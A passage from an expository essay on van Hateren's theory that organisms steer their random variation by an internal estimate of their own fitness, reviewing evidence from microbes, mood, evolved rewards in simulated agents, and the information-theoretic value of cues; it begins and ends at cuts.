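But the study didn't identify the health signal. Freddolino and colleagues suggest mTOR, a signalling pathway that combines information about nutrients, energy and stress, or else several molecules that the DNA-packaging enzymes need. Both would be good candidates for a whole-cell estimate. The experiment can't show that the cells use such an estimate, because they faced only one problem, and a signal that reflected only the uracil supply could have guided the same search.

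The proposed signal also has a different effect from x. It indicates whether each gene's last step helped, which gives the search a direction. X would only make the random steps larger when the cell was doing badly, and in the yeast model the random steps stay the same size. When the researchers separated cells with high and low URA3 activity, the difference between the groups disappeared in about 100 minutes if the cells had uracil and in 400 to 1,200 minutes if they were starving. URA3 activity therefore drifted more slowly in the cells that were doing worse, the opposite of what x would cause, though that may be partly because dividing cells dilute their old proteins.

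A similar series of experiments shows how easily the causes of recovery can be confused. Yeast had to turn on HIS3, a gene for making the nutrient histidine, in food that strongly shut the gene off. *Collective Dynamics of Gene Expression in Cell Populations* reports that the cells adapted within about ten generations and argues that selection was not responsible. According to Freddolino and colleagues, later work found that genetic mutations were the main cause. *A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges* (Osmanović, Rabin and Soen, 2025) reproduces the collapse and recovery of these populations with a model in which cells change at random during their lives and pass the changes on. The rate of random change is the same whether a cell is starving or thriving. The model's good fit to population numbers can't show what the changes were, but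 it shows that a population can recover quickly from a new kind of trouble without an estimate-driven loop.

*Transcriptional heterogeneity shapes stress-adaptive responses in yeast* (2025) adds to the evidence that variation is useful under stress. It tracked gene activity in single cells exposed to osmotic stress and found that more varied activity was linked to higher fitness. It covered only one stress and didn't test whether a cell in worse overall condition varies more.

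### Sex, dispersal and mood

Some animals vary their offspring more when conditions are poor. Water fleas, which can reproduce by cloning, often switch to sex when they are crowded or food is short, and sex produces new combinations of genes. Aphids in crowded colonies produce more winged young, which fly to plants their parents have never visited. Both responses make the offspring's surroundings or genes less predictable, and both appear to depend on a few specific cues, such as crowding. Models by the biologists Lilach Hadany and Sarah Otto suggest another reason why sex should increase in poor condition. A gene that causes unfit carriers to have sex can spread even if the carriers gain little, because sex gives it a chance to end up with a better set of genes.

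Mood is a more promising candidate for an overall estimate. Daniel Nettle and Melissa Bateson, in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders* (2012), describe mood as a lasting state that sums up recent good and bad experiences and changes how an animal responds to what comes next. For example, an animal that has had several narrow escapes should flee at a fainter rustle. Mood combines information from many parts of life, as x would, but in their account it mainly shifts the threshold for particular responses. Fleeing sooner is a change in a known direction, which van Hateren would assign to the organism's ordinary controls.

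Self-esteem might do a similar job in people. In Mark Leary's sociometer theory, self-esteem is a gauge of how well others accept us. *The evolved self has agency, purpose, and unity* (van Hateren, 2016) treats it as the perceived part of x that concerns a person's own contribution to their fitness. Human fitness here includes passing on ideas and helping one's group. On this account, self-esteem can also come from private goals, so an unknown artist may have high self-esteem because they expect success. Other parts of x would not affect self-esteem. A war, for example, can ruin someone's prospects without making them think less of themselves. Sociometer theory alone would therefore describe a gauge of only one component of fitness, though an important one for a social animal.

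Van Hateren predicts that people with a low x should behave more variably than people with a high x, at least in stable conditions. Depression is a difficulty for this prediction, because people with depression often do less and try fewer new things. Van Hateren answers that a depressed person may have a low x and still fail to change, which is maladaptive. That may be right, but it weakens the prediction. If unvarying behaviour in unhappy people is treated as a disorder, it can't count against the theory unless we have an independent way to tell when the mechanism is working properly.

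Van Hateren suggests looking for X in animals with brains among the large systems that assess biological value and predict reward. These systems combine many kinds of information, but most of what neuroscientists know about them concerns learning from reward, in which an animal repeats actions that were rewarded. They would be part of X only if they also made behaviour more variable in general when the assessment was unfavourable.

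### Simulated agents that evolve their own goals

Simulations can show whether an internal evaluation would evolve. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman placed simulated creatures in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One controlled its actions and could learn. The other rated how good its current situation was and stayed fixed for life. When the rating rose from one moment to the next, the creature became more likely to repeat what it had just done.

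Ackley and Littman's creatures died if they ran out of energy or health and reproduced if they gathered enough energy. The researchers did not tell them that food was good or predators bad, so useful judgements had to evolve. Populations that could both evolve and learn tended to last longer than those that could do only one.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched through many possible internal rewards for those that led to the highest fitness. Their agents learned to find food in a small grid world that contained boxes, and an agent's fitness depended on how much it ate. The best rewards favoured opening boxes as well as eating. Opening a box didn't itself feed an agent, but an agent that found open boxes rewarding learned a skill that later got it food.

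Both studies support the idea that selection for survival or success can produce a useful internal judgement of how things are going, but they don't show that this judgement has to be an estimate of fitness. In the box world, the most useful reward differed from the fitness measure because it had to help a limited learner. And in both studies the judgement determines which actions the agent repeats, whereas x would only determine how much the agent varies them.

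### Would selection favour more mutation?

The bacterial mutation rates fit the loop best of all this evidence, because the amount of random change rises when growth slows. Grishechkin and Karin report that biologists still disagree about whether selection favoured this rise for its own sake. It may instead be a by-product. A starving cell that copies little DNA has less need for repair proteins, and *Regulation of the Expression of nucS* suggests that this probably explains the fall in MutS and MutH. Stress also damages DNA directly, and a cell may do better with a badly repaired chromosome than a broken one.

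If bacteria mutate more under stress only because repair takes a lot of resources, their mutation rate still rises as their fitness falls, but selection isn't maintaining that relation for the sake of useful variation. Bacteria would then provide no support for the third step of van Hateren's argument, in which selection keeps x close to f.

The by-product explanation has some theoretical support. According to the reduction principle, selection in a stable environment tends to favour genes that lower the mutation rate. Suppose a fraction u of the offspring of well-adapted microbes inherit a new harmful mutation, and harmful mutations are never reversed. The population's average fitness then settles at (1 − u) times the fitness of its best members. A strain with u at 0.1% settles at 99.9% of the maximum and one with u at 1% settles at 99%, so the strain that mutates less wins.

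The principle applies to genes that change the mutation rate of every carrier equally, so it doesn't rule out a gene that raises the rate only in organisms that are already doing badly. In the example, the well-adapted microbes still produce well-adapted offspring at the same rate, so the average fitness stays at 1 − u however much the others mutate, or is slightly higher if some of them recover. Yoav Ram and Lilach Hadany developed this argument in *The Evolution of Stress-Induced Hypermutation in Asexual Populations* (2012) and found that selection can favour a higher mutation rate under stress when the environment changes. They later showed that it can also speed up adaptations that need two mutations, each harmful on its own, and that this need not lower the population's average fitness.

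These models assume that organisms can tell fairly well when they are doing badly. When Dellus-Gur, Ram and Hadany added errors that made well-adapted microbes raise their mutation rate by mistake, the harm from extra mutations returned. A rough cue may still be good enough. That would make it more plausible that the loop evolved, but it would weaken the claim that bacteria must have an accurate estimate of their whole fitness.

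Grishechkin and Karin's model removes one of the main simplifications of van Hateren's simulations, that organisms vary in only one trait. Its organisms have to match the environment in several traits at once, usually five, and tying mutation to growth still works well. A poorly adapted population whose mutation rate was tied to growth approached the best form as quickly as one with a constantly high rate, then stayed as close to it as one with a constantly low rate.

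The best rule in their model has a threshold, unlike van Hateren's smooth curve. If every individual has the same growth rate, the organism should hardly mutate until its growth falls below a critical value, which with five traits is about 29% of the maximum. Below that, the number of mutations should rise with the logarithm of the shortfall, so a cell growing at 1% of the maximum should mutate twice as much as one growing at 10%. Besides a good x, an organism needs the right strength of response to it, which depends on the environment. In the simulations, the strength quickly evolved to suit current conditions, and the population then adapted slowly when conditions changed. The population did better if individuals occasionally drew a new strength at random.

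The geneticist Michael Lynch argues that selection can improve the accuracy of DNA copying only up to a "drift barrier", beyond which the benefit of further improvement is too small, given the population's size, to outweigh chance. Enzymes that cells use only under stress copy little DNA, so selection has had less opportunity to make them accurate. They could therefore be error-prone even if their errors bring no benefit.

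A rough calculation shows how much sex weakens selection on mutation rates. Suppose a gene causes one extra harmful mutation in every hundred offspring, and each of these mutations lowers fitness by 1%. Without sex, the gene stays with the mutations it causes, which build up until each carrier has about one and loses 1% of its fitness. With sex and free recombination, half of the links between the gene and its mutations break in each generation, so carriers have only about 0.02 extra mutations and lose 0.02% of their fitness. Chance outweighs selection when an effect is smaller than roughly one divided by the population size, so selection would barely affect this gene in a population of fewer than about 5,000.

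Benefits shrink in the same way, because a gene that helps produce a good mutation is soon separated from it. Ram and Hadany's 2012 models cover asexual populations, where this separation does not happen. The hereditary version of the estimate-driven loop is therefore most plausible in large populations of microbes that rarely exchange genes, and much less plausible in mammals or birds. The behavioural version avoids the problem because an animal that finds a better way of living keeps the benefit. The best evidence for change in response to poor fitness comes from bacterial mutation. In animals with brains, any loop would have to work mainly through behaviour, for which there is much less evidence.

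### How an experiment could find X

Van Hateren proposes changing an organism's real or apparent fitness and watching whether its behaviour becomes more variable. If low fitness made some behaviour scatter 20% more widely, an experiment would need about 240 animals in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, assuming the behaviour follows a bell curve. Even if researchers found a difference, they would not know whether the animals had estimated their fitness or just reacted to hunger.

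One of van Hateren's suggestions for research on people is better suited to separating an estimate from a cue. If self-esteem draws on several sources, more opportunity to teach others should be able to make up for weaker loyalty to one's group and leave self-esteem unchanged. Such compensation would be easier to test in bacteria. Experimenters could grow *E. coli* with plenty of food in a culture cooler than is ideal for growth, then cut the food and warm the culture just enough to keep growth at the same rate. The mutation rate should rise if a shortage of food sets it, but stay about the same if an overall estimate does, because the better temperature makes up for the worse food. Temperature might affect mutation directly, so the experiment would also need a culture that is warm and well fed.

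Cells could pass this test by monitoring only their own growth, but x is supposed to reflect their prospects too. To test for this, experimenters could let large asexual populations evolve for thousands of generations in which a harmless chemical always appears shortly before some hardship. The hardship would be different each time, so that no particular defence would help. They would then add the chemical alone, with no effect on growth, and measure the mutation rate. If the cells mutated more, and if signs of good conditions cancelled the increase, the cells would be using the chemical in an overall estimate of how they were likely to fare. If no population evolved this response, even in conditions chosen to favour it, that would count against van Hateren's view that such an estimator evolves readily.

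## Why selection removes estimates that lose touch with real fitness

Suppose organisms contain X, and its output x controls how much random change they undergo. Nothing in the chemistry of X forces x to track the organism's real fitness, f. X runs inside the body, while f depends on food, rivals, disease and weather, so x could in principle vary independently of f. Van Hateren argues that selection removes lineages in which x stops tracking f. *A mechanism that realizes strong emergence* gives the fullest version of this argument, which rests on several premises. These need separate treatment because the evidence for some is much better than for others.

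### Organisms linger where x is high

Because random change slows when x is high, organisms stay longer in forms that give a high x, whatever x measures. Van Hateren demonstrated this with a version of the 2015 model in which λ, the typical size of a hereditary step, is unrelated to fitness. One in four hereditary types has a λ of 0.5 and the rest have 3.5, so a graph of the values looks like a comb. We can imagine that the types with the small λ are slightly larger than the others, and that being larger doesn't affect survival or reproduction.

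Within a few lifetimes the population takes on the same comb shape, with far more organisms at the types where λ is small. Mutations are no more likely to lead towards these types than away from them. Parents with a λ of 3.5 scatter their offspring so widely that about one in four lands on a small-λ type, as expected by chance, since a quarter of the types have a small λ. But parents with a small-λ type pass it on to roughly three-quarters of their offspring. If all types were equally fit, arrivals and departures would balance once about half of the population had small-λ types. Van Hateren calls the rule that sets λ an implicit goal, because it influences what an organism's descendants become.

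### Lingering helps only if high x goes with high f

The organisms in the comb simulation gain nothing by gathering where they do. To see what would make it worthwhile, suppose an animal can live in two ways. One gives it an f of 1.5 and the other an f of 0.5, but which one is better depends on conditions that last for months. The animal keeps to one way for an average of ten days when x is high and one day when x is low.

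If x is high for the better way of living, the animal spends ten of every eleven days in it, and its f averages 1.41. If x is high for the worse way, f averages 0.59. An x that is unrelated to the conditions will be higher for the better way about half the time, so f averages 1.0 over many changes. An animal that switched at a constant rate would have the same average.

| Share of conditions in which x is higher for the better way of living | Average f |
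|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.08 |
| 75% | 1.20 |
| 90% | 1.33 |
| 100% | 1.41 |

The left column shows C, a simple measure of accuracy. Each additional percentage point adds about 0.008 to the animal's average fitness. Van Hateren generally assumes that changes in C change later fitness in the same direction. The effect is delayed because the benefit builds up over many switches.

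Van Hateren argues that X can get started even though x has to both control random change and resemble f, and neither is any use without the other. Both help even when they are weak, he says, and each makes the other more valuable. In the example, an x that is right 51% of the time is slightly better than chance, but X would have to lower the animal's fitness by less than 0.008 for the animal to benefit overall. Evolution also need not start from chance, because a rough link can arise without selection for it, as it did in the artificial gene switch in *E. coli*, and selection could then refine it.

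### Lineages with a disconnected x lose out

If organisms differ in C and pass these differences on, those with a higher C leave more descendants and the others dwindle. In the paper on symbol grounding, van Hateren concludes that agents with no connection between x and f are "very unlikely to exist". Lineages with a weak connection could exist, but only as a small minority that is dying out.

The comb rule is an example of what selection would remove. Van Hateren thinks it is unlikely to evolve, because it does not raise fitness. If it arose by chance, it would not last, because its carriers would waste resources on it and lose out to lineages without it. The rule probably does further harm by giving organisms a very small or a large λ regardless of how well they are doing. But van Hateren did not make the comb population compete with any other, so the size of its disadvantage is unknown.

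A useless goal might also turn into a useful one. Van Hateren imagines self-reproducing robots that mutate more when they move slowly, so speed takes the place of x. The rule that ties mutation to speed is part of the robot, so it can mutate too. Variants whose rule happens to reflect their prospects of reproducing will multiply. On this account, the goal becomes an estimate of fitness "gradually, but inevitably", unless something prevents it from changing. Van Hateren expects the shift to be slow in agents as simple as a bacterium or an insect.

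"Inevitably" is too strong. If x is unrelated to f, X uses resources without bringing any benefit, so a mutation that disables X helps, as does one that brings x closer to f. Disabling mutations are probably more common, since there are usually more ways to break a mechanism than to improve it. Selection against a disconnected estimator could therefore leave the lineage with no estimator.

### In what sense the link is hard to break

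In a single organism the link is easy to break, because X and F are separate processes and either can change without the other. A drug that blocks a sensor changes x but not the food supply, and a new predator can lower f without affecting x. Van Hateren points out that X then goes on working as before. A low x still increases random change, but the organism no longer tends to end up in a better form.

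It is much harder for a lineage to keep an estimate (x) that has lost touch with real fitness (f). Selection preserves the link between x and f much as it preserves eyesight in fish. Mutations that damage the eye keep occurring, but selection removes most of them. In dark caves, where sight brings no benefit, several lineages of fish have lost their eyes. Van Hateren likewise says that the link between x and f is not hard-wired and stays strong only because selection continues.

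### The gap between the simulations and the argument

The 2015 competitions show that using a good estimate gives organisms an advantage, but they do not test most of this reasoning. Because x equalled f in every organism that had an estimate, selection had no differences in C to act on. So the runs can't show that a poor estimate would improve over generations, or that a good one would persist despite mutations that damage it.

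Van Hateren defends the assumption by noting that the model's organisms could easily estimate their fitness. They would need to register their own type (h), sense the state of the environment (E), and have some internal process that approximates the formula for f. Real organisms would have to rely on rules of thumb, because their fitness has far more causes.

Van Hateren's later papers add arguments but do not close the gap. In *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?*, van Hateren (2014) imagines a population of tiny demons that can reproduce only if they successfully operate a one-molecule engine. Both the way they estimate their fitness and the way they respond to the estimate can mutate, and van Hateren states that demons with better estimates will outperform the rest. The supporting simulations again compare modulated and fixed mutation rates.

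*Causal non-locality can arise from constrained replication* (van Hateren, 2015) gives a mathematical argument that the best amount of random variation falls steeply as a system's growth rate rises. A system can't measure its own growth rate directly, so it must use an internal approximation, and van Hateren argues that systems with better approximations will gradually take over. But the worked example assumes a system that has already evolved a close approximation.

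Van Hateren (2015), in *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena*, calls the match between x and f an assumption of the model and says it is "not a trivial matter". One example of such a match is a bacterium that lowers x when nutrients are short, or when it detects signs that usually accompany an attack by amoebae. Van Hateren assumes that even fairly rough estimates like these work well enough.

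In the paper on human cooperation, Van Hateren tested one earlier simplification, the effectively infinite population, by adding random noise to the numbers of organisms. The conclusions held unless the population was quite small. But those simulations compare different rules for helping others, and none of these papers simulates an estimator that evolves.

Two studies by other researchers come closer. In the model by Dellus-Gur, Ram and Hadany, frequent errors were harmful, which supports the premise that a fall in C lowers fitness, but the error rates did not evolve. In Ackley and Littman's simulated world, the creatures' judgements evolved but did not control how much the creatures varied.

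A direct test would combine the two. Each simulated organism could calculate x from ten readings, perhaps four of real causes of fitness and six of irrelevant factors. The weight of each reading would start at random and be inherited, and every reading would slightly reduce fitness. If van Hateren's argument is right, the weights of the relevant readings would grow and those of the irrelevant ones would shrink. The population might instead lose its response to x and settle on a constant λ. Comparing the conditions that led to each outcome would show when the argument holds.

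### Organisms with no estimator

The possibility of a constant λ also weakens the claim that organisms without the connection are very unlikely to exist. Such an organism may have an x that steers its random changes but is unrelated to f, or it may have no x at all. The argument is strong against a disconnected x, because it uses resources without bringing any benefit.

Selection is much weaker against having no estimator. In the 2015 model, populations with a constant λ near 2 coped with the changing environment on their own. They lost only when they shared it with a population that had a perfect estimate requiring no resources. Real organisms without X would be rare only if good estimators that need few resources arose and spread, and nobody has observed one. The selection argument therefore supports the conclusion that x probably resembles f if X has controlled random change in a lineage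 for a long time, but it isn't evidence that X exists.

### Whether fitness is the best thing to estimate

Even this conclusion needs to be qualified, because selection acts on x only through the random change that x causes. If x were always twice f, but the organism responded to it half as strongly, every λ would be the same and the organism would do equally well. So selection can keep x rising and falling with f, but it can't set the scale of x as long as the response can evolve too.

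Small errors in the estimate may not matter at all. In the 2015 model, when an organism 10 units away from E has an exact estimate, about 26.5% of its offspring land in the zone where they can more than replace themselves. If it overestimates the maximum fitness by 10%, the share is 26.6%. The wrong estimate does very slightly better because van Hateren did not optimise the formula for λ.

Crowding is a more serious problem because it lowers the fitness of every organism in the model, including those that match their environment perfectly. When the total population, N, is half of K (the constant that sets how strongly crowding lowers fitness), a perfectly matched organism has a λ of 1.9. When N rises to 1.1 times K, its fitness falls to about 1 and its λ rises to 3.3, even though no other type would suit the environment better. If E stays the same, mutation now lowers the average fitness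 of its offspring by 16%, compared with 6% at the smaller λ. In this situation, an x that ignored crowding would be a less accurate estimate of f but a better guide to how much to change.

Real organisms can often escape crowding by changing, for instance by moving away or eating something else, but a harsh winter may reduce an animal's prospects whatever it does. The most useful x would reflect how much a change is likely to help, which is usually but not always greater when fitness is low. In Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated box world, the most useful internal reward likewise differed from the fitness measure. So the premise that a rise in C raises later fitness is plausible on average across situations, but it doesn't hold for every improvement in accuracy. We can't tell from the 2015 competitions how large the difference is, because no population in them used an x that tracked anything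 more useful than f.

### The cost of accuracy

In *Consciousness results when communication modifies the form of self-estimated fitness* (2014), van Hateren notes that an organism can't simulate itself and its surroundings in detail, so its fitness estimate x is never exact. x also lags behind actual fitness f, because sensing and processing take time. Van Hateren argues that a delayed estimate can still work because growth rates are correlated over time, so a recent value is often still roughly right. The mechanism can't use a change in f that ends before x responds.

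A more accurate estimate also takes more effort to produce, and Van Hateren accepts that the fitness lost to this effort must be balanced against the fitness gained from accuracy. In the example of the animal with two ways of living, raising the accuracy of its estimate, x, from 75% to 90% adds about 0.12 to average fitness. Extra nerve tissue that achieved this would spread if it otherwise lowered fitness by 0.05, but not if it lowered fitness by 0.2. In the second case, selection would keep the less accurate x, which is wrong a quarter of the time.

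x may be accurate partly because it relies on sensors that selection maintains for other reasons. A bacterium has to detect sugar in order to use it, so selection keeps its sugar sensors working whether or not they feed into x. If they do, x is more likely to resemble f. A good match would therefore not by itself show that selection had favoured accurate estimation, since the sensors might be accurate only because the bacterium needs them to use sugar.

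Selection is too weak to spread very small improvements, even if they have no drawbacks. Suppose a mutation makes x right in one more situation out of every 10,000. In the same example, this raises average fitness by about 0.00008, and chance would outweigh this effect in a population of fewer than about 12,000. Errors that matter only in rare situations can therefore persist indefinitely. If a bacterium seldom meets the useless look-alikes of a sugar, a more discriminating receptor would barely raise its fitness.

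Van Hateren allows for such errors and says that evolution requires only a good enough estimate. Some irrelevant influences on x may be impossible to remove because the organism has no simple way to separate them from useful ones. An irrelevant influence may also become useful when conditions change.

### How close the link is and how fast selection acts

The argument supports a rough link between x and f, where x tends to be high when the organism is doing well and low when it is doing badly. The match should be closest for causes of fitness that are common, have large effects and are easy to detect. We should not expect x to include every cause of fitness or to weigh each one correctly.

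How fast selection removes a poor estimate depends on how much it lowers fitness. Two asexual lineages might start with equal numbers and differ only in accuracy. If their x is right 50% and 75% of the time, as in the table, the less accurate lineage shrinks to a millionth of the other's size in about 68 lifetimes. If their accuracies differ by only one percentage point, this takes about 1,700 lifetimes. For bacteria that live for an hour, these times are about three days and ten weeks. For animals with a generation of ten years, they are about 700 and 17,000 years.

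In sexual species, recombination would make the hereditary version of the loop even slower. The behavioural version avoids that problem, but genes for a better behavioural x still need many generations to spread. If the causes of fitness change faster than that, inherited parts of X will suit the conditions the animal's ancestors lived in. Learning might correct some of the mismatch within a lifetime, but only if something steers it towards real fitness.

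People are an especially difficult case because their goals are so flexible. Van Hateren recognises that a person's internal estimate, x, could stop tracking real fitness, f, but argues that a lasting tendency to do so would have led to decline and extinction, so people have probably evolved ways to limit it. At most, this restricts how far x can stray on average over many generations, and one person's x could still be badly wrong for a whole lifetime.

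## How much accurate internal information is worth to a lineage

How close selection keeps x to f depends on how much extra growth a more accurate x brings. Van Hateren's competitions don't show how much, because x was exact or nearly exact in all of them. Biologists have a general answer for a simpler case, in which organisms respond to a cue about their surroundings, as a seed might to the first spring rain. Their mathematics doesn't use van Hateren's ideas, so it is an independent check on the claim that selection favours inner states that match the environment.

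### Why the average logarithm matters

The offspring of a hypothetical annual plant develop into either a wet-year form or a dry-year form before the year's weather arrives. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and every plant in the population experiences the same weather. An offspring whose form suits the year leaves three descendants, and a mismatched one leaves none.

If all the offspring take the wet-year form, they leave 1.5 descendants each on average, but the lineage dies out in the first dry year. If half take each form, the average is still 1.5, but the lineage multiplies by 1.5 every year. After fifty years it is more than 600 million times its original size, while a lineage with only the wet-year form has almost certainly died out.

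An average over a single year doesn't show the difference because growth multiplies from year to year. Suppose 70% of the offspring take the wet-year form. The lineage multiplies by 2.1 in wet years and 0.9 in dry years, which again averages 1.5. But a wet year and a dry year together multiply it by only 1.89, compared with 2.25 for two years at 1.5. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the yearly growth factor. With base-2 logarithms, growth is measured in bits, and a lineage that grows by one bit per generation doubles each generation. The half-and-half lineage grows by log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits per generation, and the 70% lineage by 0.459.

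Biologists call this spreading of risk bet-hedging. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) gives the example of desert annuals. Some of their seeds wait in the soil for a year or more, so one drought can't kill the whole lineage.

### What a cue can add

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, solved a similar problem for a gambler who reinvests all their winnings. A lineage in effect bets on environment e by giving a share bₑ of its offspring the form that suits e. If e occurs with probability pₑ, and each matched offspring then leaves dₑ descendants, the long-run growth is

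growth = Σ pₑ log₂(bₑdₑ) = Σ pₑ log₂ dₑ − H − D

The term Σ pₑ log₂ dₑ is the growth of a lineage with perfect information about the coming environment. H is the environment's entropy, −Σ pₑ log₂ pₑ, a measure of its uncertainty that equals one bit for two equally likely environments. D is Σ pₑ log₂(pₑ/bₑ), the growth lost by producing forms in the wrong proportions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the lineage produces each form as often as the matching environment occurs. A lineage without a cue therefore loses at least H, so the plants' best possible growth without one is log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.585 bits.

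A cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. The best response is to bet in proportion to the probability of each environment given the cue. Growth then rises by exactly the average reduction in uncertainty, which is the mutual information between the cue and the environment.

Suppose the plants can detect a cue that correctly indicates the coming year's weather 80% of the time. They should give 80% of their offspring the form it indicates and 20% the other form. The lineage then multiplies by 2.4 when the cue is right and by 0.6 when it is wrong. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits, so growth rises from 0.585 to 0.863 bits per generation. The gain of 0.278 bits makes the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation about 21% higher than that of a lineage without the cue, so after 50 generations it is about 15,000 times larger.

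Hedging still matters, because a lineage that gave all its offspring the form the cue indicated would die out the first time the cue was wrong. It would triple whenever the cue was right, but it would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

Now suppose the climate changes so that the cue is right only half the time, but the lineage responds as before. It multiplies by 2.4 and by 0.6 equally often, which amounts to 1.2 per generation, while a lineage that ignores the cue multiplies by 1.5. The difference is 0.322 bits per generation, the value of D for 80:20 bets on a 50:50 environment. After 50 generations, the lineage that ignores the cue is about 70,000 times larger. The lineage that follows the cue still grows if it has unlimited room, but if room is limited, the lineage that ignores the cue would displace it.

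Trusting the cue starts to slow a lineage's growth well before the cue becomes useless. If the cue is right less than about 66% of the time, a lineage that keeps its bets fixed at 80:20 grows more slowly than one that ignores the cue.

### When the limit holds

A mismatch is rarely fatal, and the less harm it does, the less the cue is worth. In the same plants, for example, the cue is worth less if mismatched offspring can also leave descendants.

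| Descendants of a mismatched offspring | Growth without the cue (bits) | Growth with the 80% cue (bits) | Value of the cue (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.585 | 0.863 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.268 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 1.322 | 1.468 | 0.146 |

In the last two rows, the plants do best when all their offspring take the indicated form. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that a cue's value equals the mutual information if the organisms can spread their bets in the ideal proportions both with and without the cue. Otherwise, its value is at most the mutual information. If the cue is too weak to change what the organisms should do, it has no value.

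Bergstrom and Lachmann (2005) gave a simple argument for a looser limit in an earlier paper of the same title. They compare a lineage that detects the cue with one that doesn't but always produces the same overall mixture of responses. If the cue takes two values equally often, at least half of the uninformed lineage's offspring respond as the informed lineage's offspring do. The uninformed lineage therefore grows at least half as fast in every generation, so the cue can't be worth more than one bit, whatever the payoffs.

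The limit also depends on organisms facing the same conditions at the same time. Bergstrom and Lachmann consider only risks that affect the whole population at once, such as drought, and leave out those that affect individuals separately, such as predators. If half the plants grew on wet ground and half on dry ground every year, even an all-wet lineage would multiply by about 1.5 each year, and the ordinary average would predict its growth.

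The gain in growth rate is also limited to the cue's mutual information only when the organisms share the cue. If each offspring instead senses the weather independently and is right 80% of the time, about 80% of the offspring in a large lineage match the weather every year, and the lineage grows by log₂ 2.4 = 1.263 bits. The gain from sensing is 0.678 bits, although each reading carries only 0.278 bits of information. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, prove that individually sensed signals are always worth more on average than their mutual information. They attribute the extra gain to selection of the organisms that happen to receive better signals. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations*, had already shown that randomness at the level of individuals can raise the gain above the limit.

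These calculations assume that sensing the cue does not itself reduce the number of descendants. The cue's value is also the largest such reduction at which a lineage that senses it still keeps pace with one that doesn't. For the plants with the 80% cue, that is about 17% fewer descendants. *The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* measures the value of sensing in the same way for viruses that infect bacteria. Viruses with a fixed strategy release 15 new viruses from each cell they burst. Viruses that adjust their strategy to what they sense still win if they release 13, but lose if they release 12. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* makes the general point that information can lower the fitness of an organism that uses it well only if acquiring it reduces survival or reproduction.

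Further improvements in accuracy may also be worth less and less. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) proves that if the overall frequencies of environments and forms stay fixed, fitness always rises with information, but each additional bit adds less than the one before. *From bit to it* models a cell's metabolism and similarly finds diminishing returns from information about glucose, because the cell approaches its maximum growth rate.

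### Cues and estimates of fitness

All these results concern cues about the environment. A cue about rain indicates which form to take, whereas x affects only how much the organism changes.

This makes x less informative about what to do. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments, each suited to one of ten forms, and conditions last long enough for the organism to respond. A cue that identified the environment would carry 3.32 bits of information, while a perfect x that showed only whether the organism's present form was the right one would carry 0.47 bits on average. But x can draw on all the causes of fitness, including ones for which the organism has no specific response.

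The theorems support the principle that selection favours useful internal information, but they don't give the value of an accurate x. Van Hateren's competitions and the model by Dellus-Gur, Ram and Hadany do concern organisms' estimates of their own fitness, but they compare particular strategies and don't set a general limit on how much accuracy is worth.

The difference between shared and individual errors should still apply to x. Each organism calculates its own x, so random errors partly cancel across a lineage, as they do when each plant senses the weather for itself. But if a new sugar look-alike raises x in every cell, the whole lineage errs together, and the loss is more like the one from the outdated cue. In Dellus-Gur, Ram and Hadany's model, pooling signals made errors much less harmful, but it would also make any remaining errors more likely to affect all the neighbours at once.

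### The scrambling test

Mutual information counts every correlation, whether or not the organism can use it. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that the time of sunrise on Mars carries as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, though few if any species on Earth can use the Martian time. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) likewise distinguishes having a channel that carries information from using that information to survive.

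Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test for how much of a system's information about its surroundings is useful. They compare the system with a version in which they have scrambled its correlation with its surroundings and left everything else unchanged. They then measure how much the scrambling reduces the system's viability, meaning its ability to stay in existence. For example, if we moved birds that store food for the winter to random parts of the forest, their memories would no longer match where they had hidden food, and more of them would die. Moving rocks between fields would hardly affect how long they lasted, so a rock's correlations with its field contribute almost nothing to its viability.

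Partial scrambling shows how much of the information matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent in the middle of a row of five places, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But it can immediately eat food in any of the three middle places, so it loses nothing if it can't tell those places apart. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle three, which takes 1.37 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these 1.37 bits *semantic information*, the smallest amount that preserves the agent's full viability, and by their definition the rest is meaningless to the agent.

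Information can also have a negative value. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat this as information misrepresenting the world, although one could also say the bacterium detects the food correctly and responds badly. The value is an average over many situations, so a sugar signal that usually helps has a positive value even if it sometimes misleads the bacterium. The sign of the value therefore doesn't show whether the signal was misleading in a particular case.

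Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the measure of viability the test needs. They mainly use low entropy, meaning the system stays in a small range of its possible states, but note that this doesn't capture whether it keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, 2025) instead describes viability as a product of the system's own dynamics. It also treats the fitness value of information as a special kind of semantic information, with growth in place of survival.

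The test could apply to x as well as to cues. In the earlier example of an animal with two ways of living, average f is 1.20 if x is right in 75% of conditions. If we replaced the animal's x with values from animals in unrelated conditions, x would be right half the time and average f would fall to 1.00, so the accuracy of x adds 0.20 to the animal's average f. Nobody can yet do this test in a living organism, because they would first have to find x.

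### A forager with a faulty sensor

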